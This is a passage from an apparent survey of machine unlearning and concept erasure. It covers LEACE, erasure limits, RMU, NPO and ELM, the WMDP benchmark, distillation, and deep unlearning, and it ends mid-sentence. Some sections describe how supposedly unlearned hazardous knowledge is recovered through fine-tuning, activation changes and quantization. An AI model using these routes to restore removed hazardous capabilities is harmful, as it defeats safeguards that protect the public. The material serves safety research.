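Finding the documents requires first deciding what the concept includes. Rando and colleagues argue that unlearning was well defined when it meant removing one data point, and that exact solutions exist for that task. Removing knowledge of a topic is not well defined, because the knowledge may be in any number of documents and overlaps with knowledge the developer wants to keep. Cooper and colleagues support this criticism in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, where they distinguish removing the effect of data from suppressing outputs.

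Yoon and colleagues give harmless examples of the problem. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? If it has to forget Stephen King, does that include his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussions of the films? The training data don't determine the answers, so somebody has to decide what the model should forget. They would therefore reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of documents, judged by comparison with a model retrained without them, and use words such as "suppression" or "editing" for the other goals. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if each paper added a qualifier that made clear which guarantee it claims.

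Some concepts come with a precise set of examples. In a labelled image collection, the developer can delete every picture of one class, whereas ordinary text has no labels that mark off a topic. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) shows that even with such labels, many unlearning methods let an observer detect what the developer removed. A comparison model that never saw the class spreads its guesses for those pictures over similar classes in a characteristic pattern. Many unlearning methods lower the probability of the forgotten label without reproducing that pattern, and the difference exposes the removal.

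The objection to vague definitions is sound, but it doesn't make documents the right unit for hazardous knowledge. In a knowledge base, the goal that "h no longer follows from the remaining facts under these rules" is precise, and it concerns a conclusion rather than the source of the facts. An editor still has to choose h, just as a developer has to choose a policy. But a neural network has no fixed rule of inference to determine what follows from the knowledge it keeps. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is valuable and often sufficient, but they think it needs its own name and tests.

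For privacy, the document is often the right unit to remove. A person who asks a company to erase her record wants the model to be as if the company had never collected that record. Certified removal guarantees nearly this, and Guo and colleagues note that it defeats attacks that try to determine whether the record was in the training data. If her address appears in no other document and nothing else points to it, a model trained without her record cannot have learned it. The guarantee still matters if her brother's record gives the same address. The model may then reveal where she lives, but it will have learned that from his record, not hers.

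## Erasing a concept from a network's internal representations

A certificate of data removal guarantees that the removed documents have limited influence on a network, but the network may still represent the concept. Researchers can look for the concept in the network's internal representations and apply *concept erasure*, which changes those representations so that a stated class of predictors cannot recover the concept from them.

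### Vectors and probes

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a *vector* for every word or word fragment. A vector is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents a point in a space with one dimension per number. To test whether the vectors contain information about a concept, a researcher labels many texts as having the concept or not, then trains a small predictor, called a *probe*, to guess the label from the vector while the network stays fixed. If the probe's guesses on new texts are better than guesses made without seeing the vectors, the vectors contain information about the concept.

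A failed probe is weaker evidence because a different probe might succeed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. A guarantee of concept erasure has to specify which probes it covers, just as a guarantee for a knowledge base has to specify the rules.

### Linear guardedness

Vectors *linearly guard* a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss on them than the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every vector. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, which includes the usual losses for training classifiers. Suppose 30% of a set of texts are about the invented mineral zorite. The best constant predictor gives every text a 30% chance of being about zorite, and no linear predictor can do better on guarded vectors.

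Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that vectors X linearly guard a concept Z exactly when every number in X has zero covariance with Z. The covariance of a number x with Z is

Cov(x, Z) = E[xZ] − E[x]E[Z],

where E stands for the average. For a concept that a text either has or lacks, this is zero for every x exactly when the texts with the concept have the same average vector as the texts without it.

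If every group of texts has the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat a constant prediction under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average vector. Under a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. A constant prediction equal to the output at the shared average therefore does at least as well. If the averages differ, making a constant predictor vary slightly in the direction of the difference lowers at least one of the usual losses.

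Linear guardedness rules out gains in convex loss, but not every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts by a concept when the groups have equal averages. For example, suppose every zorite text scores 0, while three quarters of the other texts score −1 and the rest score 3. Both groups average 0, but a zorite text outscores a randomly chosen other text 75% of the time. If the groups are equally large, someone who labels every score above −0.5 as zorite is right 87.5% of the time.

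### The LEACE edit

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the covariance with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

From right to left, the formula does the following:

1. x − E[X] subtracts the average vector.
2. W, the whitening matrix, rescales the result so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. P keeps only the part that lies in directions that covary with the concept. A concept with two values has at most one such direction.
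4. W⁺ reverses the whitening and returns this part to the original scale.
5. The first term, x, is the original vector, from which the formula subtracts that part.

In a small example, z is +1 for texts about zorite and −1 for others, and n is +1 for questions and −1 for statements. All four combinations are equally likely. The network represents each text by two numbers, x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n. Only x₁ covaries with z, but the whitening accounts for the n in both numbers. The edit therefore subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0), which equals (z, 0), and leaves (n, n).

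Setting x₁ to zero would also guard the concept, but it would remove n from x₁ too, so the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, guards the concept with a smaller average squared change.

After LEACE edited vectors that the language model BERT produced from short biographies, linear probes could not predict a person's gender better than chance, while accuracy in predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses. To erase 18 part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information.

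Editing one layer may not be enough, because later layers compute new vectors from what remains. In *concept scrubbing*, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to each layer in turn, fitting each edit to vectors that the earlier edits have already changed. When they scrubbed part of speech from the 30-billion-weight version of the language model LLaMA, its prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. The loss of the 12-billion-weight model Pythia rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by a predictor that uses only the frequency of each word fragment.

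A language model needs parts of speech for almost every sentence, so erasing them is a severe test. A hazardous concept would normally be much narrower, and Belrose and colleagues ask for experiments on narrower concepts.

### A concept that linear erasure misses

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is their product. The concept is +1 for the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so the covariance between the representation and the concept is already zero, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers still recovers the concept exactly.

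A network can also recover the concept. The product equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which a layer with two ordinary processing units can compute. The concept can still be defined from the numbers that remain, just as "mother" could be defined from "woman" and "child". Scrubbing the next layer would remove the product once it appeared there as a single number, but someone with white-box access could read x₁ and x₂ one layer earlier and compute the product.

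Erasers that target one kind of nonlinear probe tend not to work against other kinds. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the representation, unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They argue that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and someone designing an eraser would need the key to know what to change.

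### Hiding a concept from every predictor

The edited vectors X′ must be statistically independent of the concept Z to prevent every predictor from extracting information about Z. Miklau and Suciu called the same requirement perfect secrecy for database views. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) expresses it with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Perfect erasure means I(X′; Z) = 0.

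The same paper gives an upper limit on how much of the original representation can survive:

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z).

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the original vector X that remains once someone knows the concept Z. The limit follows because the eraser takes only X as input and its output, X′, contains no information about Z. Any information X′ contains about X must therefore be information that someone who already knew Z would still lack.

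In the product example, the four equally likely vectors carry two bits and the concept accounts for one, so perfect erasure can preserve at most one bit. Keeping x₁ and deleting x₂ achieves this, because x₁ alone contains no information about the product. The editor could keep x₂ instead, but not both, as with p and q in the knowledge base.

A perfect eraser often cannot reach the limit. Suppose half of all texts are about zorite, and 80% of zorite texts and 20% of the others mention glowing. If the representation records only whether a text mentions glowing, H(X | Z) is 0.72 bits, but a perfect eraser must remove all the information about glowing. Let g be the probability, given the edited vector, that the text mentions glowing. The probability that it is about zorite is then 0.2 + 0.6g. If the edited vector carries any information about glowing, g varies with the vector, and so does the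 probability that the text is about zorite.

Erasing a concept so that no predictor can recover it must therefore also destroy every harmless feature that correlates with the concept, at least in the form the representation stores it. A richer representation may allow a compromise. If the representation also records how brightly the sample glows, the eraser could keep any part of that information that is equally common in both groups of texts.

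An eraser can preserve more information if it is allowed to leak some about the concept. For u bits of preserved information, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* bounds the smallest possible leakage between max(0, u − H(X | Z)) and u × I(X; Z)/H(X). In the product example, an eraser that preserves 1.5 of the 2 bits must therefore leak at least 0.5 bits about the concept, and the best such eraser leaks at most 0.75.

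These results assume a finite set of possible vectors and, in the paper's main setting, that no vector occurs both with and without the concept. To reach the limit, an eraser must match vectors from the two groups so that both groups produce the same distribution of outputs. Finding the best match is NP-hard, but a greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of it. The resulting erasers outperformed earlier ones on several datasets, including vectors from GPT-4. However, the matching requires knowing how often each vector occurs in each group, and for a large language model's activations, these frequencies can only be estimated from samples.

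### Harmless answers from revealing hidden states

Most unlearning methods for language models target the model's answers, so its hidden states, the vectors inside the model, may still encode the concept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) separately bounds leakage through the answers and leakage through the hidden states.

Their argument depends on the model's last step, the *decoder*, which turns the final hidden state R into a score for each word fragment in the vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving R in some direction shifts all the scores equally, the model's answers don't depend on R's position in that direction.

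Let S be the sensitive concept, C the text so far and T the next word fragment. The concept determines an average position μ along the chosen direction, and random noise with variance τ² is added to it. When R moves one unit in that direction, each score changes by a common amount to within d. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²) and I(S; T | C) ≤ d² × Var(μ).

N(μ), the entropy power, equals the variance of μ if μ is normally distributed. For example, if that variance is 9, the noise variance is 1 and d is 0.01, then the hidden state carries at least 1.66 bits about S, while the next word fragment carries at most 0.0013 bits. Training can push d towards zero without changing the hidden state.

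The proof assumes normally distributed noise that is independent of both the context and the concept. But in the model that Reisizadeh and colleagues describe, the context completely determines the hidden state, so there is no such noise. The lower bound is also zero when S can take only finitely many values, as it does for a fact h that is either true or false. Finally, the two bounds describe different observers, because only the observer who sees the output already knows the context.

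The same conclusion holds in a simpler case without these assumptions. If one number in the hidden state equals h and the decoder gives that number zero weight, anyone who reads the number learns h, but the next word fragment reveals nothing about it. This proves that a fact can be absent from a model's output while remaining in its hidden state, but only experiments can show whether this happens in unlearned models.

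Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer to produce whole answers from the hidden states of unlearned models with one billion or seven billion weights. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions about the supposedly forgotten material and tested them on the rest. The material came from three standard test sets, which cover invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology. In one example from the news set, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for a party, but decoders four layers from the end of the network recovered the correct year, 2005, from all three.

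Across the test sets, the probes recovered more information than other tests had revealed. On the news articles, the models reproduced almost none of the forgotten text verbatim, but the probes recovered a significant amount of it. On the biology questions, one method had resisted linear probes in earlier multiple-choice tests but leaked considerable information to the new probes, which had to write out an answer.

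Part of this success may come from the probes' own training. Questions about the same invented author can resemble each other, so what a probe learns from the training questions may help with the test questions. Running the same probe on a model never trained on text about these authors would measure this effect.

The paper also proposes a remedy, PARS, which trains the model to answer safely while making the best available probe perform badly. After PARS, the model correctly answered 13.0% of questions about the invented authors, compared with 26.7% before unlearning and 15.6% with the best competing method. The paper calls this perfect forgetting, but its own table contradicts that. When evaluators sampled many answers per question and measured the worst leakage in 64 attempts, the score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning. PARS makes the concept harder to recover with probes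 like those used in training, but no proof extends this to other probes.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Concepts that share part of a representation are difficult to separate. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, also from September, study this in models that generate images from text. An editor might want such a model to stop drawing horses but continue drawing donkeys. Each prompt produces a vector of activations at a chosen layer, and the vectors of all prompts that yield a horse form the horse region. Wang and colleagues derive the inequality

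γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Its symbols have the following meanings:

- κ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that overlaps the regions of other concepts. It lies between 0 and 1.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the limit that the editor sets on how far the activations for prompts about other concepts may move on average.
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement in the activations.

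If a prompt used to produce a horse and now does so with probability at most ε, that probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the prompt's activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Activations for other concepts' prompts in the overlap move at least as far. If those prompts make up a share κ of all prompts for other concepts, the average movement across all of them is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. With perfect erasure (ε = 0), any overlap makes γ greater than zero.

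For horses, Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81. They counted a horse activation as overlapping if it was as close to that of a mare, pony or similar animal as two horse activations typically are to each other. Their estimate of L is 0.174. If the edited model may still draw a horse 5% of the time, then

γ ≥ 0.81 × (1 − 0.05)/0.174 ≈ 4.4.

With the same L, a castle (κ = 0.27) would require only about 1.5. In one experiment on the concept of a horse, an editing method moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horse prompts, 8.8 for similar animals, and 3.1 for castles and cars.

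The step from the overlap to the average is weak because κ is a share of the target's region, whereas the average depends on how many prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap. Suppose the model knows 100 other concepts, of which "mare" has exactly the same region as the target, "horse", and the rest are far away. Then κ is 1, but only 1% of the other prompts need to move. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the two shares match, which is false in this example. Without that assumption, perfect erasure with perfect preservation is still impossible as long as some prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap and move as the proof assumes, but the stated minimum damage no longer follows.

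Their experiments show the trade-off. They applied thirteen erasure methods to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table gives averages for five of these methods. Erasure is the percentage of images without the target when the prompt names it, and preservation is the accuracy on similar concepts relative to the original model.

| Method | How it works | Erasure | Preservation |
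|---|---|---:|---:|
| UCE | Calculates new weights with a formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Alters the prompt's vectors during use | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| TRUST | Retrains units linked to the target | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| SLD | Steers image generation away from the target | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | Retrains against inputs that revive the target | 99.8 | 18.0 |

None of the thirteen methods achieved both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% preservation. SEOT generated images of the target in 24.5% of cases when prompts only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack. For STEREO, preservation fell steadily as the estimated overlap grew, from 32.0% for castles to 1.8% for dogs.

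Five further targets, tested with four methods, showed the same trend more weakly. The estimates of κ also depend on where it is measured. For castles, the value was 0.77 at an earlier stage of image generation, instead of 0.27. The ranking of concepts is more stable than the estimates.

*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much erasing a target concept can damage harmless concepts that overlap with it. The method describes an image's vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, then deletes the target's terms. If those terms have a total weight of 0.6 and each overlaps a harmless concept by at most 0.1, the score for the harmless concept changes by at most 0.06. Erasure therefore has little effect on concepts that barely overlap with the target. But the remainder stays in the vector and may still contain traces of the target, so the theorem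 does not guarantee that the target is unrecoverable.

The leakage bounds were written for language models, but their noise assumption fits real ones poorly. The entanglement theorem could apply to a language model if its assumptions held, but Wang and colleagues tested only image generators and ordinary objects. The proof assumes that a model cannot stop producing a concept unless the activations at the measured layer change. Editing only a language model's decoder can violate this assumption, because it changes the answers without changing any hidden state. The assumption is safer when erasure means hiding the concept from a fixed probe, whose output depends only on the hidden state. To make such a probe fail, an edit has to move the hidden states of texts about the target. If the edit depends only on the hidden state, as in LEACE, it moves any other text with the same hidden state equally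 far.

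## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it

Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained language model usually fine-tune it on a *forget set* of texts that illustrate what the model should lose and a *retain set* that illustrates what it should keep. Neither set has to come from the original training data, and there is no proof that the resulting model matches one retrained without the hazardous data. Researchers rely on tests instead, and they disagree about whether a model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge has lost that knowledge or still holds it in its weights.

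### Four training objectives

*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the continuation y of a text x. Gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = E_forget[log π_θ(y|x)],

where E_forget is the average over the forget set. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can go on damaging the model long after the forget texts have become very improbable. A common variant, gradient difference, minimises −L_forget + αL_retain. The first term increases the model's errors on the forget set, the second keeps its errors on the retain set low, and α sets the balance.

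*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler loss, NPO, to prevent this collapse. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO uses only the worse half, with the forget texts as the bad answers. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss as

L_NPO = (2/β) E_forget[log(1 + r^β)], with r = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

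Here π_ref is the original model, r is the fraction of the original probability that remains, and β controls how quickly the updates shrink as r falls. The loss can't go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound for the more stable training. NPO takes the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once a text has lost 90% of its probability. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

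Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, works on the hidden states instead of the outputs. Let M(t) be the vector that the model being trained produces for word fragment t at a chosen layer, and M₀(t) the vector that the original model produces there. RMU minimises

L_RMU = E_forget‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α E_retain‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖².

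The first term pushes the vectors for hazardous texts towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c, so that later layers can't process them properly. The second term keeps the vectors for harmless texts where they were. In practice, RMU needs to update the weights of only three layers.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) uses the model's own ability to recognise a subject. Its loss, from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, has three parts:

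L_ELM = λ₁L_erase + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_fluency.

- L_erase trains the model towards a distribution proportional to P(x) × (P(c₊|x)/P(c₋|x))^η. P is the original model's distribution, c₋ might be "written by an expert on zorite", and c₊ "written by a novice". With η = 1, a continuation that sounds nine times more like the expert has its probability divided by nine before rescaling.
- L_retain keeps the original predictions on the retain set.
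- L_fluency trains the model to write coherent text when a prompt mentions the erased subject.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ balance the parts. The third part addresses a weakness of RMU, which can make a model write gibberish about the forgotten subject. The gibberish is useless to an attacker, except that it reveals what the developer tried to remove.

### WMDP and the results of 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on a benchmark they built for the purpose, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge, rather than the complete hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore infer that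 a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A model scored similarly on these and on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public ones as a stand-in.

Retained ability was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversation. The table shows RMU's results in percent. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP.

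| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cyber, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Of three older methods, the one that worked best on biology reduced Zephyr's score only to 43.8% and nearly destroyed its ability to hold a conversation. RMU preserved that ability and changed the average MMLU score only slightly, but the model also lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects, including introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

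ELM later achieved similar scores. The preprint *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that Zephyr's biology score fell to 29.7%, while the model scored 56.6% on MMLU. Gandikota and colleagues also found that RMU disturbed the size of the hidden-state vectors through all the later layers, whereas ELM's vectors returned to normal in the middle of the network.

The first attempts to recover the knowledge failed. Linear probes on RMU's hidden states did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded quickly on the original Yi model but failed on the unlearned one after more than seven hours. Li and colleagues tried this search on only one question from each field. They also said their work did not address whether people who have the weights could retrain the model to relearn the knowledge.

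### The independent-facts test

Tests like these measure what a model answers, or what a simple probe can read. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard. Suppose the possible answers to a question are 1948 and 1949, and nobody could tell from general knowledge which is correct. If unlearning has removed the answer, the resulting weights should not depend on which year is correct. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the correct answer, Y, should be zero.

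Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
5. Test it on V.

If the model now answers questions about V, the facts must have been in its weights before the retraining, because T neither contains them nor gives clues to them. Retraining on T only makes the model more likely to answer questions of this kind, including those about V.

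The argument depends on the two groups being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birthdays assigned to invented names. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, mostly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The facts were the years of events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing (V). The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, it was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced retained accuracy by no more than 5%. In one series with RMU,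 accuracy on V remained high after retraining even when stronger unlearning had reduced retained accuracy to 25%.

The recovery rate partly reflects correct guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. The model would then have recovered a little over four fifths of its original margin above chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on false answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. That is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these methods may really have removed them. RMU's recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse, but they have just one dataset of this kind. Benchmarks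 that test unlearning on invented facts learned by fine-tuning may therefore overstate how reliable it is for knowledge from pre-training.

Training on T restores V only because the same unlearning suppressed both groups of facts. The recovery of V resembles the recovery postulate for belief sets, a comparison that Deeb and Roger don't make, but no conditionals link the facts in T and V.

Deeb and Roger also built a case in which they knew the information remained. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then "unlearned" them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge, but it could miss knowledge hidden in other ways. For example, if each fact were suppressed in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts (T)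 might not restore the others (V). The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into independent facts.

### What later evaluations found

Other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge without retraining on any of it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one attack that changed none of the model's weights but returned its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The researchers behind the attack concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than training a model to refuse.

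Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attacker. People often run a model on cheaper hardware by using *quantization*, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that this can undo unlearning. Rounding could have this effect whenever unlearning changed the weights only slightly. For example, if unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place would erase the change, because both values become 0.5.

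*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one change to the models' internal activations raised WMDP accuracy for some unlearning methods, while random changes of the same kind had no significant effect. The test did not confirm recovery for gradient difference or a variant of NPO.

Feng, Xu and colleagues raise a serious objection to some of this evidence in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They point out that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. If the retraining texts state h and the model then produces h, it may have learned h again. This objection weakens tests that retrain a model on the same facts they later measure. It has much less force against Deeb and Roger's test, which never shows the model the facts in V, and it doesn't apply to quantization, which involves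 no new data.

Work from 2026 still relies on the older methods and on fairly small models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on models with seven and eight billion weights. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods which change the weights generally rest on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what knowledge it retains. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the input, activations or output while the model runs. These preserve general ability well, but the knowledge may remain in the model, as experiments on hidden states also suggest.

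### Methods that resist longer

Several researchers have tried to make relearning slower. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, standard NPO leaves a model at a sharp low point of the loss, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning. *Sharpness-aware minimization* looks for a flatter place by solving

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + δ).

The inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ρ, that most undoes the unlearning. The outer part chooses weights θ for which the unlearning persists after that change. If a bound of this kind were proved for a real network, it would be a guarantee against small changes, but training only approximates the worst δ, and an attacker can make changes larger than ρ.

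*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that this technique helped only inconsistently. It proposes MCU, which concentrates on minor components of the hidden states. Models unlearned using RMU with MCU regained less accuracy under relearning than models unlearned using RMU alone, both on WMDP and on questions about the years of events. *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) adds a training stage after RMU. In a model with three billion weights, this stage reduced the recovery of unlearned knowledge after both hostile and harmless fine-tuning. The model also became better at learning an unrelated task, but it lost a little of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

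These improvements are real, but the researchers measured them against attacks they chose themselves. An earlier method, RepNoise, was also designed to withstand fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model using a wider range of training settings, it regained as much accuracy as the original model reached after fine-tuning.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach is to discard the old weights and train a new network by *distillation*, in which the new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs cannot pass to the student. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes unlearning harder to reverse.

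The first experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why good outputs don't prove that knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages almost exactly matched the oracle's. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised student trained to match the oracle's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same pattern appeared when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

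Developers don't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. RMU had damaged the arithmetic it was meant to keep and left more of the arithmetic it was meant to remove than the best method had, and its student resisted relearning less well.

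Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old network and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from the weights

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to give up, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student is a new random network. Distillation then restores the teacher's outputs. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% of the computation, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

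The evidence that UNDO removes hazardous knowledge is weaker. On WMDP, using a model with two billion weights, UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A developer with more data and computing power might do better, though nobody has shown this for a large commercial model. Even a student model with no more knowledge of the subject than the oracle can still learn it from scratch with enough training.

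### Raising the cost, and what failure to recover proves

Safety may not require complete removal. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard to access may be enough, although they add that researchers have overestimated resistance to jailbreaks before. Slowing the recovery of information is most useful when a company keeps the model's weights private. The company can limit how much customers fine-tune, watch for suspicious requests, and apply unlearning again before it serves the model, as Li and colleagues propose. It can also give vetted researchers access to the original model.

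The same delay gives less protection when the weights are open. An attacker can work in private for as long as they like, and only one person has to succeed, because they can publish the restored model for everyone else. For unlearning to help, recovering the knowledge must also be harder than getting it elsewhere.

If a test recovers facts from a model after unlearning, those facts were still in the weights, provided that the test didn't supply them. A failed test only makes it less likely that the knowledge remains, and how much less depends on how reliably the test finds knowledge that is there. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a fact is still in the weights, and that a test would find it nine times out of ten if it were. After one failure, the chance is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.20), or about 29%. If the test would find the fact only half the time, the chance is still 67%.

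The "nine times out of ten" figure is the weak point in this calculation. Researchers can estimate it only from cases where they know the answer, such as the model with birthdays hidden in half its layers, and a new unlearning method may hide knowledge differently. In the early RMU results, for example, the probes and the prompt search both failed, but other tests later recovered most of the knowledge from models of the same kind. Repeating similar tests adds little evidence, because whatever hides knowledge from the first test will probably hide it from the others.

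No experiment on a neural network can cover every possible prompt, probe and course of training, whereas a single query to a knowledge base covers every derivation. Reading the knowledge directly from the network's weights would avoid this problem. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies whether unlearning removes a concept or only inhibits its expression, using a two-layer network whose weights researchers can read in this way.

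## Unlearning a fact together with the facts that imply it

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on facts that give no clues to one another, but most knowledge is more connected. A model that has completely lost a fact h can still produce it if it has kept p and q, which together imply h, and can combine them. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a stricter goal, *deep unlearning*, under which nobody can deduce the target from the facts the model retains. The paper calls unlearning superficial if it removes the target but leaves a way to deduce it.

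### Recall and accuracy

Wu and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a set K of facts, each of which links two things by a relation, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). A set R of rules derives further facts from these. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and everything the rules derive from the set's own members. A method that removes the facts U deeply unlearns the target k if

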